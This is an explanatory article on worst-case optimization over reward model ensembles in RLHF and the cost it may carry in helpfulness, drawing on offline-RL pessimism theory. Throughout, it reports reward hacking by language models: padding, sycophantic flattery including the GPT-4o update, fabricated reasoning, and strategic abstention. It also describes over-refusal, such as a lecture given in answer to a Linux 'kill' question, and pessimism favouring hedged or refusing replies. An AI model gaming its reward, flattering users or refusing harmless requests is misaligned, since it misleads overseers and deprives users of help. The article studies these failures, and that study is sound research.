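# Worst-case optimization over reward model ensembles and its cost in helpfulness

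## Reward hacking in language-model training, and why caution is proposed

Worst-case optimization (WCO) trains a language model, or chooses among its replies, using the lowest score that any of several reward models gives each reply. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a score meant to reflect how much people would like the reply. Developers rely on these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because paying people to judge every reply a model produces during training would cost far too much. The scores contain errors, and a language model that trains on them for long enough learns to raise its score by exploiting those errors without getting better, which is called reward hacking. WCO is one of several cautious objectives that researchers have proposed to counter this. It may make the model less helpful, since training that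 steers a model away from doubtful replies may also steer it away from good ones.

### From preferences to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data by having annotators mark the better of two replies to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they optimize the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model's scores.

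The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that returns a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. The chance that an annotator prefers A is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if A leads by two. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged.

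Developers can use the finished reward model without training the policy any further. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n replies to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest score. Developers can also use the reward model to train the policy, and the standard algorithm for this has long been proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and PPO compares the result with a second network's prediction. PPO makes the reply's tokens (words and pieces of words) more probable if the result was better than predicted, and less probable if it was worse. To keep each step small, PPO stops adjusting a token's probability once it has moved past a set ratio in the desired direction, until fresh replies are drawn.

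Many small steps still add up to a long way. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, a charge for moving away from the starting model:

reward = r(reply) − β · log [ P_policy(reply) / P_start(reply) ]

If the trained policy is twenty times as likely as the starting model to write a given reply, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3, and the reply loses 3β points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the average penalty is β times the KL divergence. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026, although many developers switch it off when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

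KL divergence also serves as a yardstick for how hard anyone has optimized. For best-of-n the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0 for a single sample, about 5.9 for a thousand and about 10 for 60,000. The proofs in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) establish only an upper bound, so the formula can overstate the distance. A model that keeps writing the same few replies cannot move far from itself however many samples it draws.

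### The rise and fall of true quality

Researchers had often seen RLHF go wrong when it ran too long, but human labels were too expensive for them to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimization.

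The proxy score went on climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The stage after the peak is overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

PPO: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The coefficient α represents the early gain, and β, which is unrelated to the KL penalty, represents the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at distance d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak.

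Gao and colleagues found that varying the KL penalty in PPO changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but not the gold score it reached at a given distance. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to optimization moving the policy toward replies unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the patterns the reward model learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping. Independent noise in the proxy would not be enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise and gold score vary equally, each extra proxy point brings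 half a gold point on average, so the gold score would keep rising.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates reward hacking with a small calculation. A model gives each of two reasonable replies 49% of the time, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, and a third reply 2% of the time, with acceptability of 0.4. The reward model ranks the first two correctly but overrates the third. Before optimization, this error hardly matters, and average acceptability is 0.74. Strong optimization shifts nearly all the probability to the third reply, and the average falls toward 0.4.

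More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They prove that, in a simplified mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. Once K reaches about log M, further optimization only adds risk. Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and for the smallest proxy the √log M curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. A log M curve explained 99.0%, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Taken literally and without its constants, the formula implies that doubling the gain available from a thousand comparisons would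 take about a trillion comparisons.

In these experiments, a neural network defined true quality. Gao and colleagues concede that real reward models may behave differently, and that their setup leaves out the gap between what annotators mark as better and what people want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also points to theoretical work in which the decline is not inevitable. Depending on the conditions, true quality may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

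Still, reward hacking also occurs outside the synthetic setup. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning as its typical forms. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to replies containing apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model in training on legal reasoning raised its proxy reward from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, it wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test set had fallen by 43 percentage points. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was below 0.01, so a policy can evidently become much less accurate while staying so close to the reference model that a KL penalty is almost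 zero.

Commercial products have had similar problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal.

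### The case for caution

Suppose three replies are all worth exactly zero, and a reward model scores them with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, and the highest of a thousand such scores averages about 3.2. Even though the reward model's only flaw is ordinary noise, the winning score is likely to be too high, because the reply won partly because of its error.

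Overrating a bad reply also does more harm than underrating a good one. Suppose a policy writes several good replies worth between 0.9 and 1.0, and one bad reply worth −5. If the reward model scores the best reply seven points too low, best-of-n returns the runner-up and the user loses at most a tenth of a point. If it scores the bad reply seven points too high, the user gets the bad reply and loses six points. PPO compounds this error because it makes the overrated reply more probable and so samples it more often. An underrated reply becomes rare, which matters little as long as others nearly as good remain.

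Pessimism, the principle of valuing an uncertain option at the low end of its plausible range, can help only if the reward model's uncertainty varies from reply to reply and the uncertain replies are the ones it tends to overrate. If uncertainty were the same for every reply, subtracting a margin for it would lower all scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes a similar point about errors, noting that a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still picks the right reply. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives a reason to expect both conditions to hold in best-of-n, which is that the reward model is accurate only on typical replies and a search for the highest score ends up among untypical ones.

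A single reward model returns a score without indicating how far to trust it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) identifies this lack of a principled notion of uncertainty as the obstacle to pessimism. An ensemble provides a rough measure of uncertainty. Developers train several reward models on the same preference data with different random starting points. The models should agree where the data clearly favor one answer, but may differ elsewhere. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) points out that averaging their scores is not enough, because one member that badly overrates a reply can still raise the average. Using the lowest score avoids this problem as long as at least one member does not overrate the reply. Milder versions subtract a penalty for disagreement or use a lower confidence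 bound. An ensemble also takes fairly little compute, since it needs several fine-tuned copies of an existing model, whereas a larger reward model needs new pretraining.

### What the penalty cannot tell apart

When reward models disagree about a reply, the preference data did not settle how good it is, but the disagreement alone is not enough to tell why. The reply may be wrong in a way the annotators never saw. It may equally be uncommon, very specific, or about a subject such as drugs or weapons, where annotators saw few examples and disagreed about those.

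Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. A generic reply, telling the user to ask a pharmacist, scores 1.0 with a margin of doubt of 0.1. A specific reply, naming the interaction and the dose at which it matters, scores 1.5 with a margin of 0.8. After the margins are subtracted, the generic reply wins by 0.9 to 0.7, whether or not the specific reply is correct. Choosing the generic reply prevents a harmful answer if the specific one was fabricated, but withholds the most useful answer the model had to offer if it was correct.

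The asymmetry that favored caution is also weaker here. Underrating a good reply does little harm when the runner-up is nearly as good, but a hard or specialized question may have only one good reply, with the next best much worse. Worst-case optimization may also favor refusals. They are short and formulaic, and safety training supplies many examples of them, so reward models may well give them similar scores even when their scores for every substantive answer differ. This is a conjecture, and it could be wrong because reward models might consistently give low scores to refusals of harmless questions.

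### Three different costs

Critics of cautious objectives have at least three complaints in mind, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The mildest drawback of caution is that training improves the model too little. Coste and colleagues found that a KL penalty heavy enough to stop overoptimization by itself also cut the final gold score significantly. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested an objective that values each policy under the worst rewards within a set distance of the learned ones. Its gold score peaked at 0.79, against 1.20 for ordinary PPO. Their own variant reached 1.43. It is also pessimistic, but about regret, meaning how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the same rewards, so the poor result doesn't count against pessimism in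 general.

The second complaint is over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests. Lambert gives the example of a user who asked how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine command, and received a lecture on the ethics of harming living beings. Such refusals were notorious in 2023, especially those from Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Lambert thinks the training method was not solely to blame, because the developers' data guidelines and system prompts also shaped the behavior.

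The third is blandness. Nothing in the answer is objectionable, but it is so generic or hedged that it would fit many other questions equally well.

These problems can occur separately. A policy that barely improves still answers much as the starting model did, which may be neither evasive nor dull. A policy that refuses one harmless question in twenty can still have a higher average gold score than before if its other nineteen answers improved. If the gold reward model gives higher scores to hedged prose, the average will rise as answers become blander. An average quality score can therefore detect a lack of improvement but miss refusals and blandness, which is why refusals have separate benchmarks.

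Even a clear rise in refusals or hedging does not prove that the cautious objective caused it. Lambert lists hedging, over-apologizing and over-refusal among the common signs of overoptimization in early chat models, and *Better Call Reward*, in its subtitle, classes its legal model's behavior as "strategic abstention", a form of reward hacking. If reward models overrate evasive replies, too little caution can make a policy evasive as easily as too much. Identifying the cause requires a comparison with a model trained in the same way on the same data, but with an ordinary reward.

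## The conservative objectives and how each chooses a reply

An ensemble gives several scores for each reply, but best-of-n and PPO need a single number. The cautious objectives are different rules for producing that number, which then takes the place of r(reply). In PPO with a KL penalty, perfect training would make each reply's probability proportional to

P_start(reply) · e^(score/β)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If β is 0.1 and two replies start out equally likely, a lead of 0.2 points makes the leader about seven times as likely as its rival, and a lead of one point makes it about 22,000 times as likely.

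### From several scores to one

Let r₁ to r_k be the scores that k reward models give a reply, m their mean, s² their variance and s their standard deviation. The main rules are:

mean optimization: m

worst-case optimization (WCO): min(r₁, …, r_k)

uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO): m − λs²

mean minus standard deviation: m − cs

Coste and colleagues compared the first three. They consider WCO simpler to use because it has no setting to tune, whereas UWO needs a value for λ. But the size of the ensemble is in effect a setting for WCO, because the lowest of many scores is usually lower than the lowest of a few. If the reward models make independent, normally distributed errors, the minimum averages 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three models, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

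In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the fourth rule with c = 1, along with the minimum and the median. The standard deviation in the fourth rule is in the same units as the scores, but the variance in UWO is in squared units. Doubling every score would therefore leave the fourth rule's choices unchanged, while UWO would need half the λ to make the same choices. A λ that works for one set of reward models may be far too large or too small for another.

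Using a lower quantile of the scores is less conservative than using the minimum. With five models, for example, developers could use the second-lowest score, so that one very low score can't rule out a reply by itself.

A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a margin, set so that the true value lies above the bound with a chosen probability. If errors are normally distributed and s correctly estimates their standard deviation, m − 1.64s is a 95% lower bound. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, uses this form for all the methods it covers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies it to best-of-n by returning the reply with the highest lower bound at a chosen significance level. The margin comes from the statistical error in fitting the reward model.

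### An example with five reward models

This example uses invented scores for three replies to the earlier question about taking two medicines together. The exploitative reply is long, confident and wrong, but four of the five reward models score it too high. The helpful reply names the real interaction, but the fifth model scores it too low. The hedged reply tells the user to ask a pharmacist.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Variance |
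|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | −1.0 | 2.9 | 2.16 | 2.506 |
| Helpful | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.260 |
| Hedged | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.002 |

The variance here is the average squared distance from the mean, as in Coste and colleagues' definition. Some other papers divide by k − 1 instead of k, which makes it a quarter larger for five models. The rules then give these results:

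| Rule | Exploitative | Helpful | Hedged | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.16 | 1.20 | 0.46 | Exploitative |
| Median | 2.90 | 1.40 | 0.50 | Exploitative |
| Second-lowest score | 2.80 | 1.30 | 0.40 | Exploitative |
| WCO | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Hedged |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.46 | Helpful |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.41 | Helpful |
| Mean − 2 standard deviations | −1.01 | 0.18 | 0.36 | Hedged |

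Model 4's low score reduces the exploitative reply's mean by only about 0.8 points, so that reply still has the highest mean. WCO uses only the lowest score for each reply, so it rejects the exploitative reply. But it also rejects the helpful reply because of model 5's mistakenly low score, and selects the hedged reply, which no model scores low. UWO selects the helpful reply if λ is between about 0.43 and 2.87. It selects the exploitative reply if λ is smaller and the hedged reply if λ is larger.

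UWO succeeds here only because the correct low score is further from the other models' scores than the mistaken one. Model 4 scores the exploitative reply about four points below the other models, while model 5 scores the helpful reply only about 1.25 points below them. If model 5 had given the helpful reply −1.0 instead of 0.2, UWO would not have selected it at any value of λ. It would have selected the exploitative reply up to a λ of about 0.68 and the hedged reply beyond that.

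When one reward model's score differs from the others, the score alone doesn't show whether that model is right. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the general tradeoff, in which pessimism reduces overestimation errors but increases underestimation errors.

UWO penalizes unusually high scores as well as low ones. Suppose all five models give one reply a score of 1, while another reply gets 1 from four models and 6 from the fifth. The second reply has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so with λ = 0.5 its UWO score is 0. UWO therefore chooses the first reply, which scores 1, even though no model prefers it. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean, instead of the weighted variance, gives the same result. WCO rates the two replies equally.

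### The worst case for a reply and for a policy

WCO looks for the lowest score separately for each reply. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, define the worst case differently. They average each reward model's scores over everything the policy writes, and then take the lowest of these averages. Leaving out the KL penalty, the two objectives are:

WCO: average over replies of [ lowest score for that reply ]

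policy-level worst case: lowest, over reward models, of [ average score over replies ]

The average of the lowest scores is never higher than the lowest of the models' average scores. For any reply, the lowest score is at most model 1's score, so the average of the lowest scores is at most model 1's average. The same holds for every other model, including the one with the lowest average. WCO is therefore the more conservative objective.

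The difference can change which policy scores highest. In the invented example, a policy that always gives the hedged reply is worth 0.4 under either objective. Another policy gives the helpful reply 78% of the time and the exploitative reply 22% of the time. Models 4 and 5 both give it an average score of 0.79, and the other three rate it higher, so its policy-level worst case is 0.79. No other mixture of the three replies does better. Under WCO, the same policy is worth −0.06. The policy-level objective therefore selects a policy that usually gives the helpful reply but gives a wrong answer about one time in five, because model 5's high score for the wrong answer makes up for its low score for the right one.

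Yan and colleagues still consider the policy-level worst case too conservative to use alone. They argue that it often produces mediocre performance everywhere, and that it depends heavily on how well the set of reward models represents the real uncertainty. Their objective is a blend:

w · (average under a nominal reward) + (1 − w) · (policy-level worst case)

The nominal reward is their best single estimate of the true reward. Their reward model has five output heads, each predicting a mean and a standard deviation, and they take the nominal reward from the head with the smallest standard deviation. In parts of their discussion, however, they describe choosing the minimum reward, which is closer to WCO than to their formula. A blend can also help when the minimum is taken separately for each reply. If the nominal reward in the invented example is the ensemble mean, the helpful reply wins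 for any w between about 0.21 and 0.56.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a policy-level minimum for a different purpose. Each of their reward models represents a group of people with its own preferences. To find the groups, they assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on its annotators' data, and repeat. At each step of policy training, they identify the group with the lowest average reward and run PPO with that group's reward model.

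Their experiments show why a single reward model can fail a minority. As the ratio of majority to minority annotators rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the single model's accuracy on the minority's preferences fell from 70% to 42%. In one comparison, the policy from the max–min method beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. The policy from ordinary PPO on the 10:1 data did so 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. The researchers used only 50 test prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results.

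Both methods maximize a minimum, but these results are not evidence for WCO. If two groups want different things, a low score from one group's model means that the policy serves that group badly, and the method is meant to raise that score. The members of an ordinary ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so a low score from one of them may be a mistake.

### One formula behind the rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, WCO and UWO from a single expression. They treat the reward of a reply as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p can simply give each member's score equal weight. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but must pay for the change in proportion to its KL divergence from p:

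cautious score = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }

The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. This makes low rewards more likely. If C stands for E_p[e^(−r/β)], the rescaling factor, the KL divergence of this choice is −E_Q[r]/β − log C. Multiplying that by β and adding E_Q[r] cancels the reward terms and leaves

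cautious score = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

With β = 1, the exploitative reply scores about 0.53, the helpful reply 1.04 and the hedged reply 0.46. The adversary gives a model more weight the further its score falls below the others', so it raises model 4's weight on the exploitative reply from 20% to 93%, but model 5's weight on the helpful reply only to 46%. The helpful reply scores highest for any β between about 0.16 and 1.6.

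As β grows, the penalty for changing the distribution outweighs the adversary's gain, and the formula approaches the mean. As β shrinks toward zero, nearly all the weight moves to the lowest score, and the formula approaches WCO. With k reward models, the result exceeds the lowest score by at most β log k.

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

μ − σ²/(2β)

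which is UWO with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, this expression is only the beginning of a series, and the missing terms can matter a great deal. With λ = 2, which corresponds to β = 0.25, UWO gives the exploitative reply −2.85, although none of the five reward models scored it below −1.0. The full formula gives −0.60.

UWO can fall below the lowest member's score because the variance grows with the square of the disagreement. Suppose k − 1 models agree on a reply and one scores it d points lower. The mean is then d(k − 1)/k above the minimum, and the variance is d²(k − 1)/k². So UWO falls below the minimum once d exceeds k/λ, which is 10 points for five models with λ = 0.5. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores can justify such a value.

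Hahami and colleagues also propose using the KL penalty's weight as β, which would leave no separate λ to tune. In PPO runs with a KL weight of 0.01, Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.5. Taken literally, the proposal implies a λ of 50, a hundred times larger. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and need not be equal. They suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for reward models whose spread does not match their real errors. They report no experiments, so they explain what each rule assumes but don't establish which works best.

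The formula doesn't prove that uncertainty should count against a reply either. The same paper's Bayesian derivation leads to +β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which rewards uncertainty. With β = 1, it would raise the exploitative reply's score from its mean of 2.16 to about 2.74. The pessimism comes from assuming an adversary, and the reason to assume one is that optimization selects for the reward model's errors.

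The variance is also hard to estimate. With k members and normally distributed scores, the relative error of the estimate is about √(2/(k − 1)), or 71% for five members. If the true variance is 1, about one ensemble in ten will give an estimate below 0.27, and another one in ten will give one above 1.94. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 reward models. The penalty on any reply therefore depends partly on which five models the developers happened to train. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the mean-minus-variance form for small ensembles, because the later terms of the series are even harder to estimate.

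### Scores without a common zero

All these rules compare scores across reward models, but standard training does not make those scores comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry training depends only on score differences, so adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next, does not worsen its fit to the preference data. If each member of an ensemble has its own constants, the minimum and the median are meaningless.

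In the invented example, adding three points to all of model 4's scores raises them to 2.0 for the exploitative reply, 4.3 for the helpful one and 3.4 for the hedged one. Model 4 still ranks the replies in the same order, by the same margins. But the replies' lowest scores across the ensemble are now 2.0, 0.2 and 0.4, respectively, so WCO selects the exploitative reply. That reply also has the highest mean and the lowest variance, so UWO selects it for every λ. Mean optimization's choice doesn't change, because each reply's mean rises by 0.6 points.

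Shifting a model's scores downward causes a different problem. If model 1's scores were all five points lower, they would be the minimum for every reply, so WCO would follow model 1 alone and the money spent on the other four models would be wasted.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a term to the training loss for each pair of replies:

loss = −log P(preferred reply wins) + η · (r_preferred + r_rejected)²

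The constant η is small and positive. The extra term is zero when the two scores are equally far above and below zero, as with +1 and −1. Scores of 6 and 4 differ by the same amount, so they imply the same preference, but their sum of 10 is penalized. The term thus pulls every reward model toward the same zero point. *RewardUQ* calls this step often overlooked but crucial, because without it the standard deviation can be large even when the models agree about which reply is better. Reward models that learn from labels on single replies, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not have this problem.

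Other methods remove the constant by subtraction. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) works with policies that learn directly from preference pairs. It uses the log of the ratio between each policy's probability and the starting model's as a reward, and corrects this reward using held-out replies to the same prompt before taking the minimum. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) require a policy's average safety score to exceed the starting model's by a set margin. A constant that depends only on the prompt appears in both averages, so it cancels.

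### Where the uncertainty estimates come from

The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Developers can also give each member a different random sample of the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, which produces more varied reward models but takes much more compute.

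Some methods reduce compute by having ensemble members share most of the network. One trains several small scoring heads on top of one language model. Another trains several low-rank adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that modify the layers of a shared model. A third, Monte Carlo dropout, randomly switches off parts of one network on each pass and treats the passes as ensemble members.

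A Bayesian last layer needs no ensemble at all. The language model turns the prompt and reply into a vector z, and a linear layer turns z into a score with a standard deviation of

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

The matrix H summarizes how the preferred and rejected replies in the training data differed. The fewer comparisons the data contain whose replies differ in the features prominent in z, the larger u is. Computing u takes only one pass through the language model, and the resulting distribution is normal, so the formula μ − σ²/(2β) applies exactly.

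*RewardUQ* compared multiple scoring heads, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian layer on held-out preference judgments. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but it did worse than multiple scoring heads after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. Both methods improved considerably when they started from a language model already trained as a reward model. The study did not train any policies, so a method that ranks well in it may still do little to prevent reward hacking.

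A standard deviation can also measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. Some reward models predict how much people's judgments of a reply vary, rather than how uncertain the model's estimate of the average judgment is. More data would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate, but not the disagreement among people. Penalizing that disagreement counts against any reply people disagree about, even if the model has estimated their average judgment perfectly.

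Agreement among reward models also cannot rule out a mistake they all make. If model 4 had also given the exploitative reply a score of 3, that reply would have won under every rule in the table. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that estimating the risk from shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble.

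## Theory and experiments from offline reinforcement learning

The main mathematical argument for pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) on a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. For example, a hospital might use treatment records to find a better rule for choosing treatments without experimenting on patients.

### Learning without trying anything new

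In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, an agent that overestimates an action's value soon tries the action, receives a lower reward than expected and corrects the estimate. Online algorithms often encourage such trials by adding a bonus to the estimated value of uncertain actions. An offline algorithm cannot try actions, so it cannot correct its overestimates this way. As Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it comes to favor actions that are missing from the data and have mistakenly high estimates.

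RLHF has the same problem while the reward model stays fixed. The policy generates new replies throughout training, but nobody checks their true quality, so the reward model's overestimates are not corrected.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the problem with a single choice among several options with noisy rewards. If the noise has a standard deviation of one, the average of N observed rewards has a standard deviation of 1/√N. An option with few observations can therefore have the highest average by luck.

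Suppose one option is worth 1 and appears 400 times in the data, while twenty others are worth 0 and appear once each. The good option's average is usually within 0.1 of its true value, but picking the highest average still fails about 97% of the time, because at least one worthless option scores higher. Subtracting 3/√N from each average, where N is the number of times the option appears, lowers the good option's score by 0.15 and each of the others by 3. A worthless option then has the highest score in only about one in a thousand datasets.

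Jin and colleagues call the first failure spurious correlation, because the same errors that distort the estimates also determine which option the policy picks. Pessimism removes this correlation but not what they call intrinsic uncertainty, which is a lack of data about the best policy's choices.

### The guarantee

Let r(y) be the true reward of a reply y, r̂(y) its estimate and Γ(y) a margin of error. Assume that for every reply, the true reward lies within Γ(y) of the estimate. Let p be the reply with the highest value of r̂ − Γ, and let y* be the best reply. Then:

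r(p) ≥ r̂(p) − Γ(p), because the estimate for p is at most Γ(p) too high

r̂(p) − Γ(p) ≥ r̂(y*) − Γ(y*), because p has the highest penalized score

r̂(y*) − Γ(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2Γ(y*), because the estimate for y* is at most Γ(y*) too low

Together, these give

r(y*) − r(p) ≤ 2Γ(y*)

Averaged over prompts, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the average margin on the best policy's choices. Jin and colleagues prove the same result for a sequence of decisions, where the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the margins along the best policy's path. Their proof requires only that the data come from the same environment and that all the margins hold at once with high probability, so the dataset does not have to cover every action.

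The bound on the loss does not depend on Γ(p), the margin of the chosen reply. If the policy had instead maximized the estimate and chosen a reply g, the same reasoning would allow a loss of Γ(y*) + Γ(g), and the data may contain almost nothing about g. With pessimism, even a million bizarre replies with errors of a hundred points each would not weaken the bound, provided each reply's margin is at least as large as its error.

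WCO has a similar guarantee. If at least one reward model does not overrate any given reply, that reply's lowest score is never above its true reward. WCO then loses at most the difference between the best reply's true reward and that reply's lowest score. In the earlier example with five reward models, suppose the true reward is 1.4 for the helpful reply and 0.46 for the hedged reply, and no reply's lowest score is above its true reward. The helpful reply's lowest score is 0.2, so WCO can lose at most 1.2. It picks the hedged reply and loses 0.94.

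These guarantees weaken if the margins are too small, as they may be when all ensemble members share an error. If the estimate for the chosen reply is too high by its margin plus e, the loss can reach 2Γ(y*) + e.

### When the best reply is unfamiliar

The guarantee is weak when the best reply is much better than the others. In the earlier example, if one of the twenty options with one observation each is actually worth 2, it is the best option, but the pessimistic rule picks it only about 3% of the time and almost always chooses the familiar option worth 1. The rule that picks the highest average chooses the best option about 56% of the time.

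In this case, the pessimistic rule averaged 1.03, only slightly less than the other rule's 1.12, because the other rule often picked a worthless option by mistake. When none of the unfamiliar options was any good, the pessimistic rule averaged about 1.00 and the other rule about 0.03. In this example, pessimism gave up a small average gain for protection against a large loss, but it almost never found the best option.

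Pessimism can lead to overcaution. In the first example, about taking two medicines together, it resulted in the generic reply being chosen. If both replies' estimates are exactly right, that choice loses 0.5 compared with the specific reply. The specific reply's margin was 0.8, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to twice that, 1.6, so the theorem holds even though the user got the worse answer. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the theory, acknowledges that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions even if the true value there might be high.

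No algorithm can remove this weakness in general. For problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that any method must lose nearly as much in the worst case, up to factors that depend on the number of features and decisions. In these problems, their margin has the same form as the uncertainty estimate from a Bayesian last layer. If the data cover the best policy's choices well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded sequences, so four times as much data halves the loss.

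A method that is optimal in the worst case may not be optimal on an ordinary problem, and a margin for uncertainty can be valid but larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares two kinds of margin. One is calculated as if outcomes varied as much as their range allows, which the review calls overly pessimistic. The other uses the variance estimated from the data. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the range, the main part of the second margin is a tenth as large. Developers can therefore measure uncertainty more precisely to reduce overcaution without giving up the guarantee.

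### Estimating rewards from comparisons

These results assume that the data contain rewards, but preference data contain only choices between replies. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend the guarantee to this case. They assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features with bounded weights. For a language model, the features would be the network's output just before its final layer.

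Their method first finds the weights that best explain the choices, as ordinary reward-model training does. It then considers all weights within a certain distance of these, a set that contains the true weights with high probability. It scores each policy by its average reward under the weights in the set that are least favorable to that policy, and picks the policy with the highest score. The method therefore takes the worst case once for the whole policy, whereas WCO takes a separate minimum for each reply.

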